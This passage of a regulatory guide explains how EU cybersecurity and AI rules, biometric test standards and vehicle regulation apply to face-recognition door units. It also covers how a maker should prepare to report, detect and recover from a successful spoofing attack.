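The guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. They also cover products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a maker who learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Micro and small enterprises do not face fines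 for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under guidance the Commission published in July 2026, these duties continue after support ends. Makers do not have to search their old products for flaws, but a customer's complaint or a press report can start the time limit running. The guidance is not binding, but another law firm, Jones Day (2026), says authorities are expected to look to it.

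A maker may not have to report that someone has copied its model. The European Union counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission, and someone who extracts the model from a unit they bought owns that system. On a literal reading, the maker would have to report a break-in that used the copy, but not necessarily the copying itself.

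### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers attacks on the model, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

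The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set new dates for these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Providers of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

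It is unclear whether the door unit is high-risk. The biometric uses listed in the Act are remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. It defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A unit that a resident walks up to and activates probably falls outside that definition, while one that scans everyone on the pavement is much closer to it. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification. The maker should get legal advice before relying on either reading.

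Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. But the maker's declaration has to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, and the requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. A maker who has tested only the network services and the update process would have little evidence of how the system handles adversarial examples. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist includes recorded robustness tests. An assessor should read the test reports as well as confirm that they exist, since a test on clear photographs gives little evidence of how the system handles masks.

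### Vehicles and biometric standards

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle-safety regulation. For most purposes, the AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles either. Under the Omnibus, EU vehicle law is expected to include requirements like Article 15 "in due course". Until then, the main cybersecurity rule for cars in the EU is UN Regulation 155, which has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

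Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle type's life, test its protections, monitor attacks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Its list of threats includes the theft of proprietary software and the use of devices plugged into the diagnostic port to change a vehicle's settings. The list covers attacks similar to the unlocking of Full Self-Driving, which the Korean police treated as a crime by the drivers. The regulation has no specific test for whether a sticker can hide a stop sign from a car's AI model.

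ETSI EN 303 645, a voluntary European standard for consumer devices, has no such test either. It covers topics such as shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, software updates and key storage. Checking the ZKTeco terminal against it would have revealed some of the terminal's weaknesses, although the standard may not cover office terminals.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test a biometric system with photographs, masks and other false samples. Laboratories report the error rate separately for each type of attack. They also report how often the system rejects genuine users, because a system that rejected everybody would pass the attack test. The standard sets no pass mark, so the label "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" doesn't show how well a system performed unless the results are included. CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks, which need different tests.

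Google's compatibility rules for Android allow a spoof-acceptance rate of up to 7 per cent for Class 3, the strongest biometric class, and up to 20 per cent for Class 2. Class 1 is for weaker systems that can unlock the phone but that apps cannot use to confirm a user's identity. These limits are fairly generous, since five independent spoofing attempts would succeed at least once 30 per cent of the time at a 7 per cent rate, and 67 per cent of the time at a 20 per cent rate.

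| Rule | Status | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force since 11 September 2026 | Exploited flaws and severe incidents anywhere in the product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product duties | From 11 December 2027 | Mainly the device, with the model protected as a file |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The model itself, in high-risk systems |
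| UN Regulation 155 | In force in the EU | The vehicle and its maker's procedures |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary | The device around the model |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Voluntary test method | Camera, liveness check and recognition together |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Voluntary test method | The path behind the camera |
| Android biometric classes | Conditions set by Google | Sensor and models together, along with the surrounding phone software |

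### Preparing for a successful attack

If the maker learns at nine on Monday morning that a burglar has used a false face to enter a building, and the evidence is reliable, the early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and the full notification by nine on Thursday. The maker must also tell affected users and explain what they can do. These deadlines leave no time to set up an update process or find out who owns the units.

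**Detection.** An offline door unit sends nothing to its maker, so it needs a local log that the building manager can export. The log should record new enrolments, changed settings, failed attempts and matches close to the threshold. Someone has to read the log, and the manager needs an address for reporting suspicious entries. The maker should rehearse this by having a tester enrol an extra face and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

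The maker should know what share of units install an update within a week and within a month. Replacing the recognition model usually makes the stored templates unusable, because separately trained networks tend to give the same face different lists of numbers. Every resident then has to enrol again while somebody checks their identity, unless the maker has kept the enrolment photographs. Keeping those photographs would make a data theft more damaging.

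**Key replacement.** The unit needs a second trusted key from the start, in case a thief gets the signing key. The maker keeps the private half of this second key offline and uses it only to replace the signing key. Separate keys for each unit let the maker block one stolen device from its servers without cutting off the others.

Tesla could disable Full Self-Driving remotely, but an offline door unit needs a switch that the building manager can use on site to turn off face recognition while leaving cards or codes working. The owner has to hand out the cards before an incident, and testers should attack the card reader too, since it becomes the main way in.

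Makers often sell through installers or under other brands, so they may not know which buildings have their units. A register of buyers partly solves this problem. The notice to users should say which versions are affected, whether templates have leaked, and what residents should do that day. If the maker doesn't inform users in time, the national response team that received its report may do so instead.

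If the attacker used a copy of the model to prepare the false face, retraining the original may stop that face from working, but the testers have to check this.

### Flaws that no update can fix

An update cannot replace a chip's permanent first boot program, so it cannot remove a weakness to voltage glitching in that program. A new key does not help for long either, because an attacker with the same access may be able to extract it the same way. The maker can fix the next version of the chip, but every unit already sold still has the old one.

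The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to correct, withdraw or recall a product that they know breaks the rules, but its product duties do not cover units placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. The Act also exempts spare parts that replace identical components and follow the same specifications, so a maker could keep supplying the old circuit board, with the old chip, as a repair part.

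A unit installed in 2027 might still be in use in 2042, long after a five-year support period has ended. Before buying, the customer can ask whether the processor board can be replaced, whether a newer board will fit, and who pays for the replacement. If the lock's drive circuit is separate from the unit, the owner can disconnect a flawed unit and install a different reader.
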